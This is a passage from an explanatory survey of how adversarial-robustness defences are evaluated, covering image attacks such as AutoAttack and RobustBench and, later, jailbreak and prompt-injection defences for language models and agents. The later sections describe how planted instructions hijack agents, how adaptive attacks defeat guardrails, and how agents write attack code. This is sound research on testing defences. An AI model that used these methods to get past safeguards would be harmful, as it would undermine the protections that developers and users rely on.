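| Perturbations computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, other step settings and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with another adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

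Replacing CrossMax with a plain average improved the attack on CIFAR-10 more than any other single change. The attacker computes the perturbation on a copy of the network with this replacement, then applies it to the real defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had found that such full replacement worked poorly on the defences they attacked in 2018, so a technique that works well on one defence may work poorly on another.

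The evaluators reported a success rate on CIFAR-100 of 52% for AutoAttack and over 85% for their own adaptive attack. Both figures include the 36% of images that the network misclassified without an attack. Of the images it originally classified correctly, AutoAttack caused errors on about a quarter, and the adaptive attack on nearly four fifths. The test used only 100 images, so the final accuracies could be off by several points, but the difference between the attacks is much larger than that.

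An earlier version of this evaluation overstated the break. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the budget. After Fort found the error, the evaluators had one program save the adversarial images and another check them against the original images and the real defence. Such a check is easy because a claimed break comes with images that anyone can measure.

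### How much a failed attack proves

A claim that a defence is robust is harder to check than a claim that it is broken, because it rests on attacks that failed. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the evaluator is more skilled. Suppose one new defence in ten is robust, and a skilled evaluator finds a working attack on 90% of the others. If that evaluator fails, the probability that the defence is robust rises from 10% to 53%. If a less skilled evaluator, who finds attacks on only half of the non-robust defences, fails, it rises to only 18%. Further attempts add evidence only if the evaluators try different attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues found that designers commonly reused adaptive attacks from earlier work without tailoring them to the new defence.

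Nobody knows the real values of these probabilities. Designers also have a conflict of interest, since breaking their own defence may mean losing a publication. Adaptive testing makes defences harder to compare too, because a higher score may mean only that the evaluator put less effort into the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues faced the same problem when they stopped at 37% accuracy on the per-class detectors. They gave several reasons for believing that no attack would do much better. The defence and their attack were both simple, doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, and maximising the detectors' scores produced recognisable images. The last reason is weak, because ME-Net and Ensemble Everything Everywhere also had interpretable gradients and neither was very robust.

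### Language models as attack writers

If the result depends on human skill and effort, automating the work might make it less laborious and more uniform. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a person usually attacks an image defence by writing some code and running it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write that code.

The benchmark draws on almost all the papers posted to arXiv over ten years, more than 600,000, which were narrowed down to 211 diverse defences with public code. Most of that code no longer ran, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The benchmark also includes 24 implementations from a self-study course, which are known defences rewritten to be easy to analyse. A model receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return the images altered by no more than a fixed amount. The attack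 succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its original value.

This criterion makes scoring automatic, but it can misclassify a sound defence as broken. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. An attack that lowered the 45.8% by just over two percentage points would count as a success, although the network would still be far more robust than an ordinary one.

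The researchers had each model work in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM to check that the gradient is useful, and extend the attack to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in this version, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations, so most of its failures came before it had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 implementations written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Getting round obfuscated gradients is the part of the task that calls for an adaptive attack, and the model never managed it. Supplying a published attack on the same defence did not help much.

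Scores rose quickly. By July 2025, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented their results at the International Conference on Machine Learning, the best combination of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the teaching versions. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had broken nearly as many of the teaching versions (75%) but only 13% of the real implementations, so results on the teaching versions were a poor guide to performance on research code.

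These models are more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised algorithms for attacking language models, and that these outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool would evaluate defences comprehensively. Their no-free-lunch argument applies to any attack that exists before the defence, because a designer can build a defence to stop it. The argument is weaker for an agent that reads the defence's code and then writes a new attack, as a human evaluator does. In the first version of the benchmark, running a model cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so designers could afford to test their defences this way before publishing. A successful attack would be as conclusive as one by an expert, but at success rates like those of 2025, a failed attack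 would be very weak evidence that the defence is robust.

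## Standard attack suites, leaderboards and checks on the evaluation

By early 2019, researchers had broken many published defences and kept finding the same mistakes in the original tests. That February, Carlini and colleagues collected these mistakes in a guide with a checklist for designers and reviewers. They included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in several published evaluations.

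### Advice for designers and reviewers

A designer should first state a threat model, because otherwise no experiment can contradict the claim of robustness. The threat model must also specify what the attacker doesn't know. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random choices made anew for each input meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows the original output can recover the vector by subtraction.

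The evaluator has to use adaptive attacks. The attack used in training is not enough, since the network may have learned to defeat it. Running several nearly identical attacks also helps little. PGD and the earlier basic iterative method, for example, differ mainly in PGD's random start, so a second attack of a different kind is more informative.

To check that an attack has converged, the evaluator doubles the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the first run stopped too early. This check would have exposed the released model for adversarial logit pairing. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off after a few steps, below the loss that better step sizes reach. More steps then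 change nothing, although the attack is still far from the maximum loss.

Carlini and colleagues also urge designers to release their code and trained models, because even careful evaluations can contain subtle errors. Without the code, checking a defence takes much longer. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them. The released model should be the one that produced the published figures. Otherwise, a successful attack on it casts doubt on those figures but does not refute them, as happened with adversarial logit pairing.

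Designers should also report accuracy without an attack, because a defence that ruins ordinary performance may be useless where attacks are rare. A detector can catch every adversarial image by rejecting every image, so the evaluator should also plot how many genuine images it rejects at each threshold.

The checklist comes with a warning against following it mechanically, because a worthless defence could satisfy every item and PGD training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not satisfy them all. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guide could get the evaluation wrong. They attributed these errors to the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defence, so they built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

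### PGD with an automatic step size

The first two attacks in AutoAttack use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD in which the user chooses only the number of steps. The first step size is twice the budget, so with a budget of eight levels it is sixteen levels, enough to cross the whole allowed range. The attack explores the region with large steps, then uses smaller ones to search more closely around the best image found.

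APGD halves its step size when periodic checks show too little progress. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size is halved if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the highest loss found hasn't improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, the search restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. Each update also includes some of the previous move, which keeps the search from changing direction abruptly.

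Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions were defences that masked their gradients, where a constant step size of twice the perturbation budget worked best. The average gain was small. Average accuracy was 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the strongest fixed-step version.

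Changing the loss made a bigger difference. Cross-entropy is vulnerable to large logits, as the ballot networks showed. If a three-class network outputs the logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, multiplying the logits by 100 reduces the loss from about 0.14 to about $10^{-87}$, which the computer rounds to zero.

The second APGD attack therefore uses the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

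$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong class, so the loss is positive only when a wrong class has the largest logit. If the correct class has logit 5 and the other two have 3 and 1, DLR is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives $-200/400$, which is still $-0.5$, because the factor cancels. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the formula uses only differences between logits.

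APGD with the DLR loss reduced average accuracy on the same 43 networks to 48.5%, more than five points lower than with cross-entropy. The plain margin loss, which omits DLR's denominator, did nearly as well on average but was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some networks. DLR needs at least three classes, so an evaluator could not have used it on the two-class ballot networks.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which tries to make a chosen wrong class $t$ overtake the correct one:

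$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2} .$$

The changed denominator keeps the loss from becoming constant when the target is already the third-largest class.

### FAB, Square and the combined result

The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, whereas PGD searches for the largest loss within the budget. FAB approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface, moves the image to that surface while staying close to the original, and repeats. The attack succeeds if the final change fits within the budget.

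The Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if the network's scores move towards an error. Because it uses no gradients, it can succeed on a network whose gradients are useless.

| Attack | Search | Maximum effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | largest loss | 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | each of nine wrong classes | 900 steps |
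| Targeted FAB | smallest change to each of nine wrong classes | 900 steps |
| Square Attack | random patches | 5,000 queries |

The four attacks run in sequence, each on only the images where the earlier ones failed. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it, so the result is the per-example worst case that Carlini and colleagues recommend. Running them in sequence also saves computation, because the first attack succeeds on most of a weak network's images.

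Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but two classifiers, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Many of these papers appeared at leading conferences after the 2018 failures had made the problem well known. Croce and Hein used the same attack and settings on every classifier, so the results also helped to identify which ideas worked. They propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

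### RobustBench and its entry rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this evaluation into a public leaderboard. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the designers' figures.

The leaderboard accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions, each meant to exclude a way of stopping standard attacks without becoming more robust:

- The gradient with respect to the image must generally be nonzero. Otherwise only weaker attacks without gradients work, or someone has to write a special attack. Thermometer encoding would fail this condition.
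- The classifier must be deterministic. Random choices make gradient estimates noisy, and a label that changes from one run to the next makes robust accuracy itself harder to define.
- The classifier must not run an optimisation loop on each input, as Defense-GAN does, because differentiating through the loop is very difficult or expensive.

These rules exclude whole families of defences, even though some of them might work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but prefer reliable figures to an open competition with inflated ones. They intend to relax the rules if someone finds a standard test that works for the excluded defences.

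AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a network listed on the leaderboard, which shows the lowest accuracy from any attack in a separate column, "best known robust accuracy". For the three leading CIFAR-10 networks in 2021, all trained with adversarial examples, further attacks lowered the AutoAttack figures by at most 0.06 points. This suggests that AutoAttack's bound is fairly tight for such networks, though these attacks resembled those already in AutoAttack.

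In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. It was published in 2024 and trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The best robust accuracy in 2021 was 66.56%. An attacker who could change each colour value by at most eight levels could still fool the top network on about a fifth of the test images that it otherwise labelled correctly.

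On ImageNet, the best entry listed in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* had 59.6% robust accuracy and 78.9% clean accuracy. The list dates from 2024, so newer networks may have higher scores. The two leaders' scores aren't directly comparable, because the ImageNet perturbation budget is half as large and the task has a hundred times as many classes.

The extra column matters because an overestimate of little more than two points can change the ranking, as the second entry on the CIFAR-10 list shows. That entry, MeanSparse, takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal features. Applied to a network with the same design and training as the leader, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. APGD combined with BPDA, the differentiable stand-in described earlier, reduced this to 73.10%. On RobustBench's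 CIFAR-100 leaderboard, MeanSparse would also have ranked first with its AutoAttack score of 44.78%, but the stronger attack reduced this to 42.25%, just below the leader's 42.66%.

### A front end that hides the gradient

Larger errors occur when a defence blocks all four attacks at once. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* deliberately built such a network. It placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one epoch with a very low learning rate. The denoiser changed the images so little that clean accuracy stayed the same, but it severely masked the gradients.

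This is surprising because the front end lacks the features that usually cause this effect. It is fully differentiable and has a shortcut connection of the kind designers add to help gradients pass through deep networks. Under 50-step PGD, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 0%, but with the front end it was still 88%.

The Square Attack still reduced this classifier's accuracy to 1%. To stop it, the evaluators combined three networks and chose one at random for each query, so that a random patch might seem to help only because the network had changed. The Square Attack left this ensemble with 74% accuracy.

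An attacker who knows the design can ignore the front end. It returns nearly the same image it receives, so adversarial examples made on the classifier behind it also fool the complete system. PGD with gradients from that classifier alone reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 3%.

The highest false reading came from classifiers that already had some adversarial training. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at a test budget of 8/255, with the budget used to train the classifier behind the front end in the first column.

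| Training budget and system | No attack | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack added | Front end bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, single network | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| 2/255, random ensemble | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 8/255, single network | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| 8/255, random ensemble | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the ensemble trained at 2/255 by more than 70 percentage points. The test used 500 images, so the uncertainty is only about three points. The accuracy remaining under the last attack probably came from the classifiers' own adversarial training, since ensembles of ordinary classifiers kept almost none.

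RobustBench would reject the ensembles because they are random, but people also use AutoAttack outside the leaderboard. When the software detects randomness, it gives a warning that is easy to miss and suggests a version that averages gradients. That version leaves out the Square Attack, the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that doesn't rely on gradients. The evaluators put the Square Attack back for the ensemble figures in the table, which made the test stronger.

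Randomness alone did not defeat AutoAttack. On random ensembles of three different network designs without front ends, it measured accuracy slightly below the members' average under PGD, as expected from a stronger attack. The single networks in the table are more worrying for the leaderboard because they seem to meet all three entry conditions. AutoAttack measured 41.0% robust accuracy for one whose true robust accuracy was at most 15.2%. The Square Attack succeeded on many images that the gradient attacks had missed, which a careful evaluator would have recognized as a familiar sign of gradient masking.

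### Dummy classes that absorb the attack

A defence can also leave the gradients intact and exploit the attack's objective. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied defences that pair each real class with a "dummy" class, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs. Training steers clean images towards their real class and adversarial images towards that class's dummy. If the dummy for "cat" has the highest score, the system still classifies the image as "cat".

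AutoAttack tries to make the correct class score lower than some other class, and the easiest one to raise is often the dummy. Suppose that the real class has a logit of 4, its dummy has 6 and the strongest wrong class has 5. The usual margin is $4 - 6 = -2$, which normally means that the attack has succeeded, but the system still gives the right answer. With $K$ real classes, and the dummy for class $y$ numbered $y+K$, a real success requires

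$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) \;-\; \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i \;<\; 0 .$$

In the example this quantity is $6 - 5 = 1$, so the attack has failed.

The attack by Yu and colleagues pushes down both the real class and its dummy. It adds two losses, one for each, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, where

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}} .$$

The constant $c$ controls how sharply the attack switches between the two, and a value near 2 worked best against one of the defences. With this value, $\alpha$ is about 0.02 in the example, so the attack puts nearly all the weight on lowering the dummy logit. When the two logits are equal, it weights them equally. Both losses divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, which protects the attack from the rounding errors that large logits cause.

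| Training with dummy classes | Dataset | AutoAttack | New attack, 100 steps | New attack, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| MART | CIFAR-10 | 50.2% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| Consistency | CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% |
| PGD | CIFAR-100 | 25.2% | 16.6% | 10.6% |

MART and consistency training are variants of adversarial training. The bar chart at the start of the paper gives somewhat different figures for the first row, 56.8% under AutoAttack and 26.4% under the 1,000-step attack, but the gap is again about 30 points. In the comparisons described earlier, plain PGD training reached 44% to 47% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The dummy classes therefore seemed to improve on PGD training by more than ten points, but under the best attack, accuracy with them falls below those figures for plain PGD training.

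The three entry rules would not exclude these networks, because they are deterministic, have useful gradients and need no optimisation loop. The rules cover the ways of stopping AutoAttack that Croce and colleagues knew about. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, another recent defence, had high accuracy when its designers tested it with AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack removed most of that accuracy.

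### Planting an example for the attack to find

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test for whether an attack is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The test changes the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists near each test image, then checks whether the attack finds one. If it doesn't, the attack's failure to find adversarial examples for the original network is poor evidence that none exist.

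They call this the binarisation test, because it replaces the network's last layer with one that chooses between two classes. For a single test image, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Draw random images close to the original, well inside the budget, and others at the very edge of the budget.
2. Pass all of them through the unchanged earlier layers of the network and record the internal features.
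3. Train a new last layer to label the inner images 0 and the edge images 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the original image, which now has the label 0.

Every edge image is within the budget and has a different label from the original, so each one is an adversarial example. The earlier layers stay the same, so any gradient masking in them is still present in the test. The evaluator also scales the new layer's outputs to the range of the old logits, because some attacks fail only when logits are very large or very small.

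The test would be worthless if any attack could pass it, so the evaluator also tries random images within the budget, about as many as the attack would query. If random search often succeeds, the planted examples are too easy to find. Narrowing the gap between the inner and edge images makes the test harder, because the two groups become harder to tell apart.

Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted examples must escape detection. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass if the detector rarely rejects anything in the modified task. The second version therefore requires the attack to find examples that the detector rejects. An attack must take the detector into account to pass both.

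Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published, peer-reviewed defences, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defences. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious problems in the evaluations of the other two and broke both defences with stronger attacks. The stronger attacks on these defences passed the test, so the test does not fail every attack.

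They compare a robustness evaluation to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without proving the theorem false. Similarly, if an evaluation fails the test, reviewers have grounds to distrust its robustness figure before anyone has produced adversarial examples for the defence itself.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the planted examples may be easier to find than the real ones. The standard test can also miss a fault in the part of the network that it replaces. For example, a dummy-class defence relies on its final outputs, which the evaluator removes by installing a two-class layer, so AutoAttack could pass the test and still give a wrong estimate of the defence's robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues advise designers of unusual defences to build their own version of the test.

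Pintor and colleagues proposed indicators of attack failure, which need no change to the network. They measure what happens inside a gradient-based attack as it runs and reveal problems such as vanishing gradients. The indicators can point to the cause of a failure, whereas the binarisation test shows only that the attack missed something. But they are designed for gradient-based attacks, while the binarisation test also works for attacks that use only the network's predicted labels and for examples transferred from other networks.

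### A lower bound from random noise

Better attacks and better checks can only tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy. Randomised smoothing provides a proven lower bound for changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. The smoothed classifier adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and returns the label that an ordinary classifier gives them most often.

Let $p$ be the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, if $p$ is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

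$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The formula comes from the worst case. An attacker who moves the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among classifiers with the same $p$, the winning label's share falls fastest when the boundary is flat and at right angles to that movement. The share then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $r = R$.

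Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. RobustBench uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. To certify that budget with the same noise, the classifier would have to label at least 97.7% of the copies "cat".

In practice, developers estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. With 1,000 copies, the limit is about $2.5\sigma$.

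A larger $\sigma$ gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but the classifier then has to recognise noisier images, so it makes more mistakes even without an attack. The usual ℓ∞ budget allows each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 8/255. If they all change by that much, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74. Covering this with $p = 0.99$ takes noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, three quarters of the range from black to white, and few small pictures remain recognisable under that much noise.

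Methods designed for other norms avoid this conversion, but certified robustness was well below measured robustness when the standard evaluations appeared. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best defences without proofs often seemed orders of magnitude more robust than provable ones. Croce and Hein likewise judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training at large perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10. RobustBench reports only upper bounds on robustness, because Croce and colleagues expect these to be much closer to the true value than certified lower bounds.

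A certificate also covers only the images it was computed for, so each new image a user submits needs its own certificate to guarantee that no small change will alter its label. In this respect, provable defences give weaker guarantees than cryptographers can give for their algorithms.

The two kinds of bound are most useful together, provided they refer to the same classifier and the same budget. Suppose a smoothed classifier correctly labels 420 of 1,000 test images with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 leaves 620 images correctly labelled, including those 420. The true robust accuracy on this test set is then between 42% and 62%. The other 200 images are undecided, and the range can be narrowed by a better attack, which lowers the 62%, or a tighter proof, which raises the 42%. If an attack changes the label of a certified image within its certified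 radius, either the software has an error or the random sample was misleading.

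## The same evaluation problem in language models and privacy defences

Language model developers defend against two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce content the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while working for the user. Designers usually test their defences on a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general-purpose search that uses little computing power. *The Attacker Moves Second* re-tested twelve such defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

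### Training on known attacks

Three of the twelve defences used adversarial training, which trains the model on examples of attacks. The min-max objective is the same as for images, but the inner maximum is harder to approximate. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this approximation a hard combinatorial problem and notes that the training strengthens robustness to the types of attack it includes. According to *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), searching for worst-case text means evaluating many candidates, which takes a lot of computation inside a training loop.

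Language models are difficult to attack partly because text is discrete. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly and follow the gradient, but cannot make a similarly small change to a word. The number of possible inputs does not fully explain the difficulty, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments gives about $10^{94}$ passages of twenty, far fewer than the number of images within an ordinary CIFAR-10 perturbation budget.

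As in single-step adversarial training, developers replace the worst case with attacks that are practical to run, and the model then does well against those attacks. But the failure arises differently. A network in single-step training can reach a degenerate minimum by making its own attack harmless, whereas training updates can't change a stored attack text. If a model resists stored texts but fails on new ones, it has overfitted in the ordinary sense.

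The similarity is stronger if developers search for new attacks on the current model during training, because the model can then learn to make the search fail. The three defences used training examples made with both hand-written rules and optimisation, so either failure is possible. Testing the training attacks on an undefended model would help to distinguish the two failures, as it did on ImageNet.

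### What image researchers could take for granted

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those in image classifiers. Researchers have not solved robustness to small pixel changes after a decade of work, even though that problem has a clear goal and a strict limit on the attacker.

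An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the response is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Early tests checked the response for set phrases, and many later ones count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. A model may also count as broken if it repeats harmful text that the user supplied, although this reveals no new weakness.

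The inputs to language models have no natural limit either. Image researchers adopted norm bounds because a large enough change to a picture, such as replacing a cat with a dog, changes the correct label. A language model should not produce forbidden content whatever the input, so any text is a valid attack. Under some threat models, the attacker can also retrain the model, so evaluators have to search over its parameters, which are often a thousand times as numerous as the input values.

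Automatic searches such as PGD find adversarial images far better than people can, but Rando and colleagues report that people still outperform automated methods on text. Evaluators of language models therefore have no equivalent of AutoAttack to use as a minimum test. The AI agents that now write attack algorithms may change this.

Since people cannot read every response, evaluators often use another language model as a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels across different attacks and models, and found that judges that did well on ordinary data became unreliable on responses produced under attack. Individual judges' scores were not consistently related to human assessments. A judge can also favour a defence that filters responses with a similar model, because the defence blocks the responses the judge would have flagged and lets through those the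 judge misses.

Measured robust accuracy for images can only be too high, but a judge's errors can make measured attack success too high or too low. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge flags 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the others. It flags 40 + 95 = 135 responses, so the measured attack success is 13.5% instead of 5%. If 500 responses are harmful, it flags 400 + 50 = 450, so the measured attack success is 45% instead of 50%. *The Attacker Moves Second* avoided this problem by checking its successful attacks by hand.

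Companies also change their hosted models without notice, so a second team may be unable to test the same system. It is also harder to measure how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness, because a classifier has one accuracy figure, while people use a language model for many different tasks. This loss needs to be measured because a defence can look perfectly safe by refusing every request.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers study narrow, formally defined sub-problems if they want to advance scientific understanding, as image researchers did with norm bounds. They still see value in attacks on loosely defined problems when the potential harm is clear and immediate, but they want papers to state which purpose they serve.

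### Is the field making progress anyway?

Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views, one of which is that the work has become harder because researchers have finally turned to real security. Researchers could have invented bounded problems for text, such as attacks of a fixed length, but mostly chose not to. This explains the difficulty, but an unbounded problem is still hard to measure.

Another view is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image errors. A classifier must label some images "cat" and not others, while a language model should never give certain answers. Some defences therefore look for internal signs of a forbidden answer and stop the model when they find them. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that detectors based on a similar idea failed for images.

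Companies can also protect a model with several layers of defences and keep some of them secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from running reproducible adaptive tests. Kerckhoffs' objection to secret designs also applies here.

Rando and colleagues agree that newer models may be harder to attack on average but see little improvement in the worst case. Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, illustrate the difference. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompt injections against the model in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. Some targets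 therefore seem much harder than others, but the success rate for a single attempt is still a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

### Refusals credited to the wrong component

A published figure can also be misleading when the attack is strong enough. Many systems place a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens requests, in front of a language model that also refuses some requests itself. Evaluators usually report the combined result and credit it to the guardrail. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two contributions. When the guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so an evaluator can count the guardrail's blocks $G$ and the model's refusals $M$ separately. The guardrail's share is

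$$\frac{G}{G + M}.$$

The table gives results for one text-only guardrail placed in front of two open models. The figures are per 100 harmful requests.

| What the guardrail received | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
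| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The setting in the last row can occur only in a test, because the defender in a deployed system does not have the plain request. The benchmark stores the plain request next to the disguised one, and the software may pass the plain one to the defence by mistake. Attack success was 1% in that setting, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail read what the attacker had sent.

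A stronger attack would not reveal this error, because however well the attacker disguised the request, the guardrail would still receive the plain version and block it. Both tests used the same attack, requests, defence and judge, and differed only in the text given to the guardrail.

The guardrail blocked 28 to 30 in 100 disguised requests but lowered attack success by only 9 to 20 percentage points compared with no defence, probably because some of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. In the unrealistic test, the reduction was 38 to 59 points.

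How much an ineffective guardrail matters depends on how often the model behind it refuses requests itself. When 100 requests were given as images, a text-only guardrail blocked none of them, but the cautious model behind it refused 91. With a guardrail that also reads images, the system refused all 100, and the guardrail blocked 99 of those. On a less cautious model, the attack success rate was 60% with no defence, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the guardrail that reads images.

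Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of error in tests of a defence that re-checks the model's first answer and may have it rewritten. The defence's largest measured benefit fell from 63 points to 3, and was no longer statistically significant, when it received only what the attacker had sent. The plain request made no difference to how well the defence detected attacks, though they had expected it to help. It mattered when the model rewrote its answer, because the model was then answering a different prompt from the one under test. A third defence, which paraphrases the input, reduced one attack's success from 57% to 2% whichever text the test supplied, so the error does not affect every design.

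The defence's original code has only one field for the prompt, so it cannot distinguish the two versions. Zhang and colleagues also examined four other code collections and a benchmark. They found a risk of the same mix-up there, but no published figure that it had inflated. Their evidence shows that the error is easy to make and can be large, but not how common it is.

### Defences that act outside the model

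Some defences against prompt injection assume that the model may obey malicious text. They use a separate program to check each action the model attempts, such as sending an email or transferring money, against a policy, rather than trying to recognise the text. Narisetty and colleagues compare this to the solution for a similar attack on databases, where developers stopped trying to recognise malicious input and instead set the structure of each query before inserting the user's text.

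Designers have mostly tested these defences on fixed lists too. One defence, Progent, reduced attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol for a harder test, in which the attacker knows the policy and may target any part of the defence, including the records of where data came from and users' approvals. Evaluators measure harmful actions, the tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and the extra computation.

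The first run of the protocol used Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and part of AgentDojo. Progent's checks follow fixed rules, but a language model writes and updates those rules, and the adaptive attack targeted that model. The table gives mean attack success over three runs.

| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
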